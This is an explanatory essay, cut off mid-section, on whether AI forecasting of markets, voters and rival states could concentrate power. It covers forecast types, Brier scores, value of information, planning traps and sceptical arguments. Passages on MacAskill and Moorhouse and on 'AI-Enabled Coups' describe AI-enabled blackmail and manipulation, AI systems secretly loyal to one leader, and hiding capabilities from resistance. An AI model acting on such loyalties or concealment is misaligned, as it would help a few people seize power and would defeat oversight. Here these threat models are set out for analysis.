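# Whether AI Prediction of Markets, Voters and Institutions Could Shift the Balance of Power

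## How a better forecast could become power

Governments, companies and political campaigns use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict what markets, voters and rival states will do. Alexander reported in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that the best systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions about future events. The question is whether controlling such systems could bring lasting power, meaning the ability to secure outcomes that others would otherwise block or take for themselves.

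Better forecasts could shift power between states. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI developer OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) define situational awareness as the ability to perceive, understand and anticipate events, and argue that an advantage in it carries over into operations and policies. They think it possible that only the United States and perhaps China could afford the systems that matter, but also that the important thresholds could be cheap enough for small groups to reach.

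Power could also move from citizens to their own government. The national security figures whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed feared pervasive surveillance, suppression of dissent and decisions made by fewer people. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* says that government use of AI must avoid concentrating power. Among companies, the worry is that large ones will keep growing. *The Geopolitics of Information* (2019), an essay by Eric Rosenbach and Katherine Mansted for Harvard's Belfer Center, describes a loop in which more data lets a firm build better products, which bring in more users, who supply more data.

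Better forecasting could also shift power between AI developers and everyone else. Pruet and colleagues observe that the skills of frontier models, the most capable at a given time, have tended to improve together, so the first group to reach one threshold may be the first to reach many. So far, forecasting fits this pattern only loosely. By Alexander's account, the leading AI forecasters usually come from specialised startups, and general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind.

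### Three kinds of forecast

A predictive model turns data into probabilities about unobserved events or behaviour, whether past, present or future. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) treats prediction as filling in missing information, such as where an enemy unit is now or where it will be next week.

An ordinary forecast gives the probability that something will happen, for example that the opposition will win the next election. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as a recession next year if the opposition wins. A causal forecast estimates what difference an action or event would make, such as how much an opposition victory would itself raise or lower the risk of recession.

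People easily mistake a conditional forecast for a causal one. In Alexander's example, an already bad economy helps the opposition win and stays bad into the following year. Some invented numbers show how large the error can be. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong on election day. The opposition wins 80% of the time if the economy is weak and 20% if it is strong. A recession follows 60% of the time after a weak economy and 10% after a strong one, whoever wins. A perfectly accurate conditional forecaster would put the risk of recession at 50% if the opposition wins and 20% if it loses, even though the election result has no effect on that risk.

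The remedy is to hold the other variables fixed, especially the state of the economy, and compare cases that differ only in who won. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 branches. Alexander thinks it would be absurd to ask people to forecast them all, but that using an AI would only cost somewhat more. The method works only if the list includes the variables that matter, and its answers are hard to check because only one branch actually happens. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore testing AI systems on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. A game has fixed rules and a complete record of its variables, so success there would be encouraging but wouldn't prove that the method works for elections.

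How much does a forecaster's client need the causal kind? Often not at all. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare two people thinking about rain. One must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, and needs to know whether dancing causes rain. The other must decide whether to carry an umbrella, and needs only the chance of rain. They write the effect of an action X₀ on a payoff π, where Y is the outcome (rain), as

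dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ (evaluated at Y) + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the prediction part, the value of the umbrella, which depends on how much rain falls. The second is the causal part, how much the action changes the rain multiplied by the value of that change. The second term is zero for an umbrella because carrying one doesn't affect the rain. A rain dance has only the second term because it could help only by changing the rain.

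"Prediction Policy Problems" gives a real example of a decision that, like whether to carry an umbrella, requires predicting an outcome but not knowing its cause. It used the claims records of Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, to predict which patients would die between one and twelve months after a hip or knee replacement, too soon to benefit from it. It estimated that giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to lower-risk eligible patients would avert 10,512 futile procedures and redirect $158 million a year. The change would also postpone surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have lived.

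In much of finance, a forecast is useful even to someone who can't change the outcome. A fund that expects a recession can sell shares without knowing how to prevent one. But campaigning, deterrence and economic coercion mostly require knowing how to change what someone else does. An AI system could therefore be excellent at ordinary forecasts and still give a campaign manager little help.

### Measuring the edge

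The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, with an outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) writes the score for a single question as (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is the outcome. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so a forecaster who averages above 0.25 would have scored better by always answering 50%.

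Even an ideal forecaster rarely scores near zero. If an event really has a 70% chance, and no available data or skill could improve that estimate, a forecaster who answers 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Answering 100% would worsen it to 0.30. The remaining 0.21 comes from irreducible uncertainty, the part of an outcome that nobody could predict.

The predictive edge is the amount by which one party's forecasts are more accurate than its rivals'. In a 2024 test that Lee and colleagues describe, superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) had a Brier score of 0.096 as a group, and the median answer of the general public scored 0.121, where lower is better. Gaps between serious competitors tend to look small on this scale. They may still have large effects, because the Brier score gives a question about a film award the same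 weight as one about a war.

### From data to lasting gain

Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Turning a forecast into power takes more steps, and any of them can fail. Someone must have data, make a forecast from it, reach a decision, and have the means to act on the forecast, such as capital, armed force, legal authority or control of a supply. The action must then bring a gain, and the gain must last.

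Data may be missing or biased, or an opponent may have tampered with them. According to the Belfer Center essay, the Stuxnet malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges also sent false readings to the monitoring software to hide the attack. A model trained on those readings would have forecast normal operation with high confidence.

The forecast can fail even on clean data, because some uncertainty can't be reduced or because the opponent changes its behavior. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that a clever adversary facing a machine that is good at one problem will change the problem. This is a serious objection to any claim of lasting advantage in war, where the other side has a strong incentive to become harder to predict. It matters less for problems without an adversary, such as forecasting next month's demand for fuel.

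To act on a forecast, someone has to decide how much each possible outcome is worth. Goldfarb and Lindsay call this judgment. They expect machines to do best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics and administration, and people to keep the advantage where data are sparse and goals disputed, as in strategy and command. If so, prediction would help a state manage its supplies long before it helped the state decide whether to go to war. Their paper *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) also argues that cheaper prediction makes good data and clear judgment more valuable, so an organisation short of both may gain little from buying the best model.

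Organisations also ignore or misuse what they have. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mainly on how well forces assimilate it. He compared an unprepared force to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". The problem extends beyond the military. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared an algorithm's predictions with judges' bail decisions and concluded that judges seem to respond to noise as if it were signal.

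A forecaster also needs the means to act on a forecast. In the nineteenth century, the Rothschild family ran a network of agents and couriers across Europe that brought it financial and political news ahead of others, an example the Belfer Center essay uses to show the value of fast communication. The family also had the largest business fortune of its day, so it could act on that news. A village shopkeeper with the same courier would have had too little money to profit from it.

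The last two links depend on other people. People may respond to a prediction about their behaviour in ways that make it wrong, and rivals may obtain the same forecast. Any gain lasts only if the winner turns it into something rivals cannot copy, or renews its advantage faster than they catch up.

### What a forecast is worth

Economists measure the middle of this chain as the value of information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* gives the standard risk-neutral definition, which is the expected monetary benefit of learning an uncertain outcome before choosing. The same calculation works for a forecast that is only sometimes right.

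Suppose a trader must prepare for either high or low demand, each equally likely. A correct choice pays 100 and a wrong one pays 0. Guessing yields 50 on average. A forecast that is right 60% of the time raises the expected payoff to 60, so it is worth 10. A perfect forecast would be worth 50.

This useful forecast has a Brier score only slightly better than that of always answering 50%. A forecaster who puts 60% on the more likely outcome, and is right 60% of the time, scores 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, against 0.25 for always answering 50%. That improvement of 0.01 has raised the trader's income by a fifth. The gain is proportional to the amount at stake, so someone with 100 million at stake would gain 10 million from the same forecast.

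But a more accurate forecast has no value if it doesn't change a decision. Suppose the trader also had a third option that always paid 65. Acting on the 60% forecast would yield only 60 on average, so the trader would take the 65 with or without the forecast, and the forecast's value would fall from 10 to zero. A forecast that was right 70% of the time would be worth 5, because acting on it would yield 70 on average.

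So far the trader has had no opponent. In a zero-sum contest, where one side's gain is the other's loss, what the rival knows matters as much as what the trader knows. Suppose two rivals each name the level of demand they expect, and if only one is right, the other pays them 100. Against a rival who guesses and is right half the time, the holder of the 60% forecast wins 30% of rounds, loses 20% and ties the rest, for an average gain of 10 a round. If the rival gets the same forecast, both always give the same answer and neither pays the other, so the first side's gain disappears even though its forecast is as accurate as before. In general, the expected gain per round is 100 × (p − q), where p is that side's chance of being right and q is the rival's.

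However, equal knowledge does not always lead to an even result. Dreef and Borm (2003), in *On the Role of Chance Moves and Information in Two-Person Games*, begin with a poker player who pays an accomplice to hold a mirror behind the opponent, and ask what the mirror is worth if the opponent has one too. In their example, a coin toss selects one of two payoff tables, and either player may or may not learn the result before moving. Player 1's expected winnings, which Player 2 pays, are as follows.

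| | Player 2 does not know | Player 2 knows |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 does not know** | 2.50 | 1.86 |
| **Player 1 knows** | 2.79 | 2.14 |

Learning the result always helps the player who learns it. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) reaches the same conclusion for a much wider class of zero-sum games, in which more information cannot hurt the player who has it. Yet Player 1 does worse when both players know the result (2.14) than when neither does (2.50). Player 2 has moves that make better use of the knowledge, so it is worth 0.64 to Player 2 and only 0.29 to Player 1. Player 1 would prefer that neither player could learn the result, but once both can, Player 1 is still better off learning it. Two states with identical forecasting systems could be in much the same position if one had more effective ways to act on its forecasts.

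Outside zero-sum contests, shared knowledge can leave everyone poorer. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel borrow an example in which two players guess the colour of a card, the second after hearing the first. If both are right, they get $2 each, and if only one is right, that player gets $6. When neither knows the colour, they do best to give different answers, and they average $3 each. When both know the colour, they both name it and get $2 each.

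Hirshleifer (1971) pointed out that superior knowledge can enrich its holder even when it is of no use to society. Jaffe and Rubinstein, in *The Value of Information in Impersonal and Personal Markets*, agree that in the pure exchange market he described, new private information has private value but new public information has no social value. Forecasts that help people prepare for a flood or a shortage are different, because everyone can benefit from acting on them. That is the hope behind *The near-term potential of AI forecasting*, which proposes using cheap AI forecasts to produce information as a public good. Wider access to such forecasts also reduces the private advantage anyone can gain from them.

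People who disagree about AI and power mostly disagree about particular steps between a better forecast and power. They dispute how predictable societies are, whether people defeat forecasts by reacting to them, and whether better prediction has won its users money, votes, diplomatic advantage or control over supplies. They also disagree about how long a lead in prediction would last, and whether signals intelligence and navigation charts are good precedents for it.

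## The case that AI prediction will concentrate power

Pruet and colleagues treat a state's understanding of its rivals as a source of national power, alongside armed force and resources. A state that understands its rivals poorly may strike first out of fear or fail to notice that one is overtaking it, while a large advantage in understanding may make a state bold because it is confident of winning. Pruet and colleagues compare AI to the marine chronometer, a navigation clock that helped European navies threaten countries they previously couldn't reach.

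Their paper mostly asks questions. But two of its suggestions, about secrets and about planning, would both favour whoever has the best AI.

### Learning secrets without spying

Pruet and colleagues call a fact about the human world, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans, a social secret. A technological secret, such as a trick in weapons physics, differs in that a good enough scientist could rediscover it. Security measures protect a social secret, and so does the difficulty of predicting what people will do. Spies and codebreakers try to get past the security measures. An AI system might overcome the difficulty of prediction by working out from public facts and past behaviour what the cabinet probably decided.

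In the extreme case, they suggest, AI could roughly reconstruct a discussion that nobody had leaked or overheard. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, warned them that enemies could use patterns in how American forces operate to find them. A state with the best AI might learn more about its rivals while those rivals see almost nothing of the work inside its data centres.

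The evidence they cite for this is thin. Two of the three studies identify individuals in supposedly anonymous data, and the third describes a model that predicts human behaviour in psychology experiments. Researchers in those fields have many similar cases and can check the answers, but a cabinet may decide on war once in a generation, and outsiders may wait decades to learn what its members said.

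An inferred secret also comes without proof. A stolen document might settle whether a rival intends to back down, while a model might only put the chance at 70%. Pruet and colleagues don't address this objection, but a defender could answer that governments already act on uncertain intelligence, and that raising an estimate from 50% to 70% can change a decision. This answer works only if the government has good reason to trust the 70%, which is hard to establish for events this rare.

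### Planning further ahead

The second suggestion concerns what Pruet and colleagues call the planning horizon, which is how many decisions ahead a planner can reliably judge consequences, given limited time and computing power and imperfect information. A planner whose horizon is too short will make moves that look attractive at first but turn out badly several decisions later.

Logistics is cited as a classic case. In an invented example, South must supply its army by either a slow inland road or a shorter coast road. The numbers are South's gains or losses compared with using the inland road.

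```
South chooses a supply road
├── Inland road: 0
└── Step 1: South moves to the coast road
    └── Step 2: North protests but does nothing
        └── Step 3: South closes its inland depots (+3 so far)
            └── Step 4: North seizes the hills above the coast road
                ├── Step 5: South withdraws its army: −8
                └── Step 5: South leaves its army without supplies: −12
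```

If South looks three steps ahead, it compares +3 with 0 and takes the coast road. If it looks five steps ahead, it sees that the best outcome there is −8 and stays inland. North can set this trap on purpose, for example by leaving the coast road unguarded, only if it can also see five steps ahead. When one side can see enough steps further than the other, it "can set traps the other cannot avoid."

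More computing power therefore helps in jumps. In this example, going from three steps to five saves South's army, but going from five to six changes nothing. North doesn't need to be sure that South is short-sighted. Suppose North gains 8 if South takes the bait and loses 1 if South declines it. If p is the chance that South takes it, North's expected gain is 8p − (1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above one in nine. Pruet and colleagues expect AI to make traps like this easier to set and more common.

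All this assumes that South can't see further ahead by buying access to a better model, taking more time or asking an ally, and that it judges each move only by calculation. But a general who can't see five steps ahead may still refuse to close the inland depots, on the principle that an army shouldn't depend on a single road, and the trap would then fail.

North's forecast also has to be right. If each of the five steps goes as predicted 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, all five do so only 59% of the time. At 80% a step, it's 33%. Pruet and colleagues partly address this by defining depth to count only as far ahead as a planner remains reliable despite noise. But that leaves open whether anyone can reliably see five steps ahead in a real conflict. On this point they cite a paper on problem-solving by language models and an economic model of how people reason in games, neither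 of which is about a state facing a suspicious enemy.

### Moving knowledge to the centre

The economic version of the argument starts from a dispute about central planning. In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1945 that no board could have that information. A shipper knows which lorries are travelling half empty, and a shopkeeper knows what the regulars like. Much of this knowledge is hard to put into words, and conditions change quickly. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) notes that central planners would therefore struggle to react in time as well as to collect the knowledge. Hayek concluded that decisions should stay with the people who have it.

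Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case for decentralisation. They model a firm with a headquarters and two local managers, such as the managers of two cafés in a chain. Ownership matters because it affects how hard people try. A manager who owns her ovens can still earn a living from them if she falls out with the chain, so she has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat. If headquarters owns both cafés, she loses that fallback, but headquarters can run the two together.

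Two numbers decide which arrangement is better. The first, λ, is how many times more productive a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés jointly. The second, α, is the share of that effort's ordinary productivity that the manager would keep if she worked alone. The part of her incentive that depends on ownership is proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés and to 1/6 + α/2 if the managers do. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

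λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always works harder when it is the owner, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more productive. If α is 0.2, for example, joint direction must make her effort more than 1.6 times as productive.

However, the condition applies only if headquarters can obtain the managers' knowledge. While that knowledge stays in their heads, headquarters gains nothing from coordination even if it owns every oven, so local ownership is always better. This is Hayek's conclusion expressed as a model. AI undermines this conclusion by turning what the managers know into records and trained models that headquarters can own. Brynjolfsson had argued similarly in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that people keep the power that comes from knowledge locked in their brains, and that codified knowledge is easy to concentrate.

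The other obstacle is that headquarters can attend to only so much at once. With N cafés, of which headquarters can process K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten cafés and α still at 0.2, λ must exceed about 2.5 if headquarters can track only five of them. If AI lets it track all ten, a λ of 1.24 is enough.

Forecasting has already moved some authority from shops to headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recount that in the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to forecast customer traffic and tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each shop would stock.

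The broader evidence is weaker. The four largest US retailers' share of the market rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, and firms that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow larger. Both findings fit the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of prediction, and bulk buying and cheap imports could also have helped big retailers.

The most direct objection comes from the economist Avi Goldfarb, Lindsay's co-author. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb writes that knowledge can also move from the center of an organization to its branches. A franchise's headquarters knows much more about marketing and supply chains than its café owners do, while the franchise manual already covers many local decisions. With good enough AI, a café owner could forecast demand and manage stock without the chain.

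Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that the logic can run this way, but reply that the centre still has the advantage where the parts of a business depend heavily on one another. That is persuasive for a delivery network but much less so for a group of cafés. It also doesn't address Goldfarb's other complaint, that they give no specific reason why powerful AI would spread slowly. Who gains may also depend on the kind of AI. In Ide and Talamàs's model (*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, 2023), autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while AI that only assists humans mainly benefits the least knowledgeable.

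### Firms that predict their users

In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier made the case about consumers. He described "siren servers", powerful computer networks that collect people's data, usually without paying for it, and analyse it in secret for their owners' benefit. One of his examples was health insurance. An insurer that can predict who will fall ill can try to cover only the people who won't. It then gains by leaving the risk with everyone else, without making anyone healthier.

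Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) describes a market in predictions. Companies such as Google collect more data about their users than they need to run their services, turn the surplus into predictions of what those users will do, and sell the predictions to advertisers and other businesses. Zuboff argues that competition pushes companies from predicting behaviour towards steering it, because the most reliable way to predict what people will do is to influence them.

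Tumin and Edelmann (2025), in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, generalise this last step. They argue that a forecast has little effect if it only appears in a report, but one that sets off an alert, reorders a queue or triggers an automatic response affects people before anyone has visibly made a decision. For instance, a hospital's risk score can determine which patients a doctor looks at first. On this account, the power belongs largely to whoever chooses the thresholds and the system's goals.

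The writer Cory Doctorow objected in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that the big technology companies owe their power to monopoly far more than to any special ability to predict or control people. A company that owns the only search engine most people use can charge advertisers a great deal even if its predictions are mediocre. A possible reply from Zuboff's account is that a company that can steer its users doesn't need to forecast their behavior very well. But the argument then depends on how well the steering works, and a company can't steer users without a large captive audience. Monopoly and prediction are hard to separate because each helps a company gain the other.

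### Foresight as one route to control

Writers who worry about much more capable AI treat prediction as a smaller part of a broader risk. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in a decade or less. One danger they list is "super-strategy", in which an ambitious leader could use AI to test thousands of plans, find material for blackmail, play opponents off against each other and "build accurate predictive models of other key players' behaviour".

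Power could also concentrate in ways that don't depend on forecasting, such as through armies of robots that obey one person, or an economy in which most income goes to the owners of capital. Foresight could still help with some of these. A company or country that is ahead in AI might recognise which minerals, sites or patents will matter and secure them before its rivals understand their value.

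In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a very small group could seize a state. They assume AI well beyond the systems of the time, able to surpass the best human experts at strategic planning, persuasion, weapons development and hacking. They worry mainly that AI could remove the need for human supporters. Soldiers and officials can refuse illegal orders, but AI systems that replace them might be loyal to a single leader, openly or in secret.

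In their argument, prediction would make a coup less risky to attempt. Someone planning a coup today has to work out who would go along with it, and a wrong guess can be fatal. A leader with exclusive access to a powerful AI adviser could ask it which officials would resist and which military AI systems would obey, but would still need the robots to carry out the coup.

Exclusive access is the step most open to challenge, and Davidson and colleagues give reasons to doubt it themselves. One dataset of the most expensive models includes four groups between 2000 and 2020 and more than twenty after that, and cheaper methods or theft could help others catch up. They think these reasons are weaker than the reasons to expect exclusive access, which include rising costs, possible government mergers of projects, and AI that speeds up its own development. They also argue that competition between companies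 wouldn't remove the danger, because a chief executive or head of state could still restrict the best unreleased models to a few people inside one project.

### How large an advantage

These writers make claims of very different sizes. The smallest is that better prediction gives its user a modest edge, so that a retailer wastes less stock or a government is surprised less often. A good test would be whether, among users with similar money, staff and authority, those with better forecasts do better. The Mrs. Fields case comes fairly close to showing that authority shifted inside one company, but it doesn't show that the company gained on its competitors.

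A larger claim is that the edge compounds, because the winnings pay for more data, computing power or talent, which produce better forecasts. Rosenbach and Mansted's loop of data, products and users is one example. Supporting this claim requires evidence that reinvestment extends the lead faster than rivals erode it. If reinvestment adds 20% a year to a lead and imitation removes 30%, the lead shrinks by 10% a year and halves in under seven years. If the two figures are swapped, the lead doubles in a little over seven years.

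MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example of how a lead could widen even without such reinvestment. Suppose two economies follow the same path, with a growth rate that keeps rising, but one is a unit of time ahead. If the follower's size at time t is e^(t²), the leader's is e^((t+1)²), and the ratio between them is e^(2t+1). The leader is about 2.7 times as large at the start, 20 times as large after one unit of time and nearly 150 times as large after two. With ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay at 2.7.

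One objection is that a follower can copy the leader and so progress faster than the leader did. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that a leader could use a temporary advantage to block followers by buying up scarce resources, filing patents on a huge scale or shaping regulation. These methods work only where courts and governments allow them.

The largest claim is that one country, company or person could gain decisive dominance, the ability to overrule everyone else. Pruet and colleagues distinguish a world in which AI's benefits rise gradually with resources from one in which they jump. Only in the second could a small lead become decisive. But a country that is falling behind in that world also has the strongest reason to attack the leader's AI programme before it is too late, so the prospect of dominance could provoke an attack that prevents it.

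One reply, from Davidson and colleagues, is that a small group might hide how capable its systems were until resistance was useless. Another, from MacAskill and Moorhouse, is that a country could come to dominate peacefully by being first to claim the vast energy and materials in space. Neither reply depends much on prediction. The evidence for dominance would have to come mainly from weapons, automated labour and the security of AI projects, and a country that was only very good at forecasting its rivals would still need most of those things to dominate.

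## The case that the advantage will be small or will go to others

Sceptics have two reasons for doubting that the best predictive models will give their owners much power. Some think human affairs are so unpredictable that a machine can do only slightly better than skilled people. Others expect machines to become much better at forecasting, but think the benefit will go to whoever holds the data or has the authority or practical ability to use a forecast.

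### A low ceiling on prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that any advantage from AI prediction will be small. They call AI "normal" because they think people can keep control of it as they would of any other tool, and that it will change society over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

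Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have far more of it than their distant ancestors did, with much the same brains, because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they compare AI alone with people using AI, and they think it will rarely do much better. Chess is an exception because it rewards fast calculation, and someone who plays alongside a chess program can hardly improve on its moves.

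In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasting is limited mostly by "irreducible error", the uncertainty no forecaster can remove, and that skilled people already come close to that limit, unlike in chess. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly humans who work in teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

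Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion covers only acts that require people to sacrifice something. They complain that some tests of AI persuasion only asked people whether they believed a claim, and that others asked them to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway. They concede that they haven't settled how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poorly calibrated probabilities or limited patience. They also exclude military AI, so they say little about whether a general could use AI to predict an enemy's next move.

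If forecast accuracy has a low ceiling, the first country or company to reach it wouldn't stay ahead for long, because it couldn't improve further and its rivals could catch up. In a zero-sum contest, the leader's gain would then disappear.

### How much room is left

Some of the evidence for a ceiling on predictive accuracy comes from *Prediction Without Markets*, a 2010 study of American football, baseball and cinema takings. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, beat polls and very simple statistical models by only a tiny margin. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, returns to it in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026). Reeves thinks most questions people care about are like next month's weather, where a simple rule achieves most of the possible accuracy.

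Alexander replies in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) that the margin seems tiny only when it is compared with the wrong thing. In sport, a model based on both teams' past results did 0.8 of a percentage point better than one based only on which team was at home. The markets did another 0.4 better, a large improvement given that it is half the gain from learning how good the two teams were.

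Sports leagues also use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, which makes results harder to predict. Nobody does the same for wars or elections. In the 2010 study, the best forecasters improved on a constant answer of 50% by 0.04 on the Brier score. Professional forecasters on the website Metaculus improve on it by 0.13, on a set of mostly geopolitical questions. Some geopolitical questions are easy, though, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. The larger improvement shows that geopolitics is more predictable than sport, but not that a machine could do much better than the professionals.

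Reeves and his co-authors had already addressed the point about evenly matched teams by repeating the football analysis using only games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record. In these games, the crudest model's typical error was 15.1 points, up from 14.5. The best market's was 13.0, only slightly better than the 13.5 of a simple model that used past results.

Alexander makes three guesses about how good an AI forecaster could get. Each assumes that AI will improve on the best humans by as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before it. The scores are on a scale where ordinary professionals get about 35, the best human team gets 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster gets 100. The last column shows the average probability the AI would have assigned to events that happened and that a market of skilled humans had put at 50%.

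| AI improves on the best humans by as much as... | Score | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| markets improved on simple models | 56 | 54% |
| the best human team improved on ordinary professionals | 65 | 56% |
| chess programs improved on top players | 85 | 62% |

Alexander calls the arithmetic napkin maths, and puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70%.

An improvement from 50% to 54% implies a considerable edge. Suppose the AI's probabilities are accurate and equally far from 50% on every question. For the probability it gives to the outcomes that occur to average 54%, it must give 64% to the likelier side and be right 64% of the time, because 0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36% is about 54%. To average 62%, it must be right about three times in four. Anyone who could bet against a 50% market with either record would do very well until other traders caught on. Prediction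 would be unimportant in a high-stakes contest only if the ceiling were lower than Alexander's lowest guess.

A more basic objection is that people can't tell from their own failures how much is predictable. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) gives the example of protein structures, where human methods stalled at about 40% accuracy and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. The 40% plateau could easily have been mistaken for a limit. But a protein's structure already exists when a scientist tries to predict it, whereas the result of next year's election depends on things that haven't happened yet. The example shows that a plateau is poor evidence of a limit, but it doesn't show that elections can be predicted with high accuracy.

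*AI is Not Normal Technology* also asserts, prematurely, that events are already falsifying both of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions. They predicted that AI would not clearly outperform trained forecasters, and the Forecasting Research Institute's results in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* fit parity better than an AI lead. On persuasion, the essay cites a study in which GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than human debaters when it could tailor its arguments to the individual. People give up nothing by agreeing with a debater, so that isn't the kind of persuasion Narayanan and Kapoor meant. The essay's reports of suicides linked to chatbots are closer to it, but they don't show whether a trained human would have been less dangerous.

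In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), Alexander calls the prediction about forecasting a great test case and expects a decisive answer within two years. The low-ceiling view would be wrong if AI beat teams of superforecasters on new geopolitical questions by a wide and growing margin, even when the teams had simple tools. It would gain support if AI stalled near the human level in forecasting but kept improving at other things.

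Reeves expects more or less that second outcome, but doesn't find it reassuring. He thinks AI will become wildly superhuman at most tasks but not at forecasting, which he compares to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. If he's right, AI could still shift power through its other abilities, even if its forecasts give little advantage.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since put less weight on any single prediction. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they say their core claim is about the long causal chain between a more capable model and its effects on society. Many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, maintained that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. On this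 version of the argument, even if AI became much better than people at forecasting, the owners of the best models might still gain little.

### Who decides what to do with a forecast

How accurate a forecast can be depends on what information the forecaster has. Just before an interest-rate announcement, outsiders may be uncertain about a decision that the central bankers have already made. A mediocre model with private data can therefore predict better than an excellent model without it. The effect of a forecast also depends on who is entitled to act on it.

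In *Power and Prediction* (2022), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb treat AI as a fall in the price of prediction. Like Goldfarb and Lindsay, they expect this to make judgement more valuable, but they add that it can change who does the judging. The person who made a forecast has usually also decided what each outcome was worth, but once a machine makes the forecast, someone else can make that decision.

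A hypothetical bank earns 10 on a loan if the borrower repays and loses 90 if not, so it breaks even when the chance of default is 10%. A manager who also expects another 20 of future business from each customer who repays would lend at any risk up to 25%. That manager would approve an applicant with a 15% risk, while one who counts only the 10 would refuse, although both have the same forecast. When loan officers estimated the risk in their heads, head office couldn't easily tell a bad forecast from a generous judgement. If a model supplies the 15%, head office can set one threshold for every branch. A regulator could also set the threshold, as could a new lender that has never employed a loan officer.

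London's taxi trade is an example of the advantage going to others. Drivers of the city's black cabs spend years memorising its streets, and navigation apps, which predict the best route, gave much the same skill to anyone with a phone. A large part of the trade went to ride-hailing companies such as Uber, whose strength was organising drivers and passengers rather than having the best maps. A few platforms came to set the fares and allocate the work, so control of the business went to them rather than to the makers of the navigation apps or the newly skilled drivers.

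Those who expect power to concentrate can argue that when head office sets a threshold once and applies it everywhere, a few people gain authority that hundreds of loan officers used to share. Given enough records of past decisions, a model can learn to predict the judgements people would make as well as the outcomes. Alexander expects shrewd institutions to hand some of their strategic thinking to AI if it becomes much better than people at forecasting. The book's theory explains why power might move, but gives no general reason to think it will move to more people. Its emphasis on judgement would look mistaken if AI developers with no customers, licences or experience in an industry began to beat established firms through better predictions alone.

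### A better forecast without authority

Flint, Michigan, had to replace lead water pipes after its drinking water became contaminated, but it had no reliable record of which houses had them. Jacob Abernethy and Eric Schwartz of the University of Michigan built a model that used each house's age, location and other details to estimate the chance that it had lead pipes. Alexis Madrigal reported in *The Atlantic* in 2019 that crews who used the model in 2017 found pipes to replace at well over half the homes where they dug.

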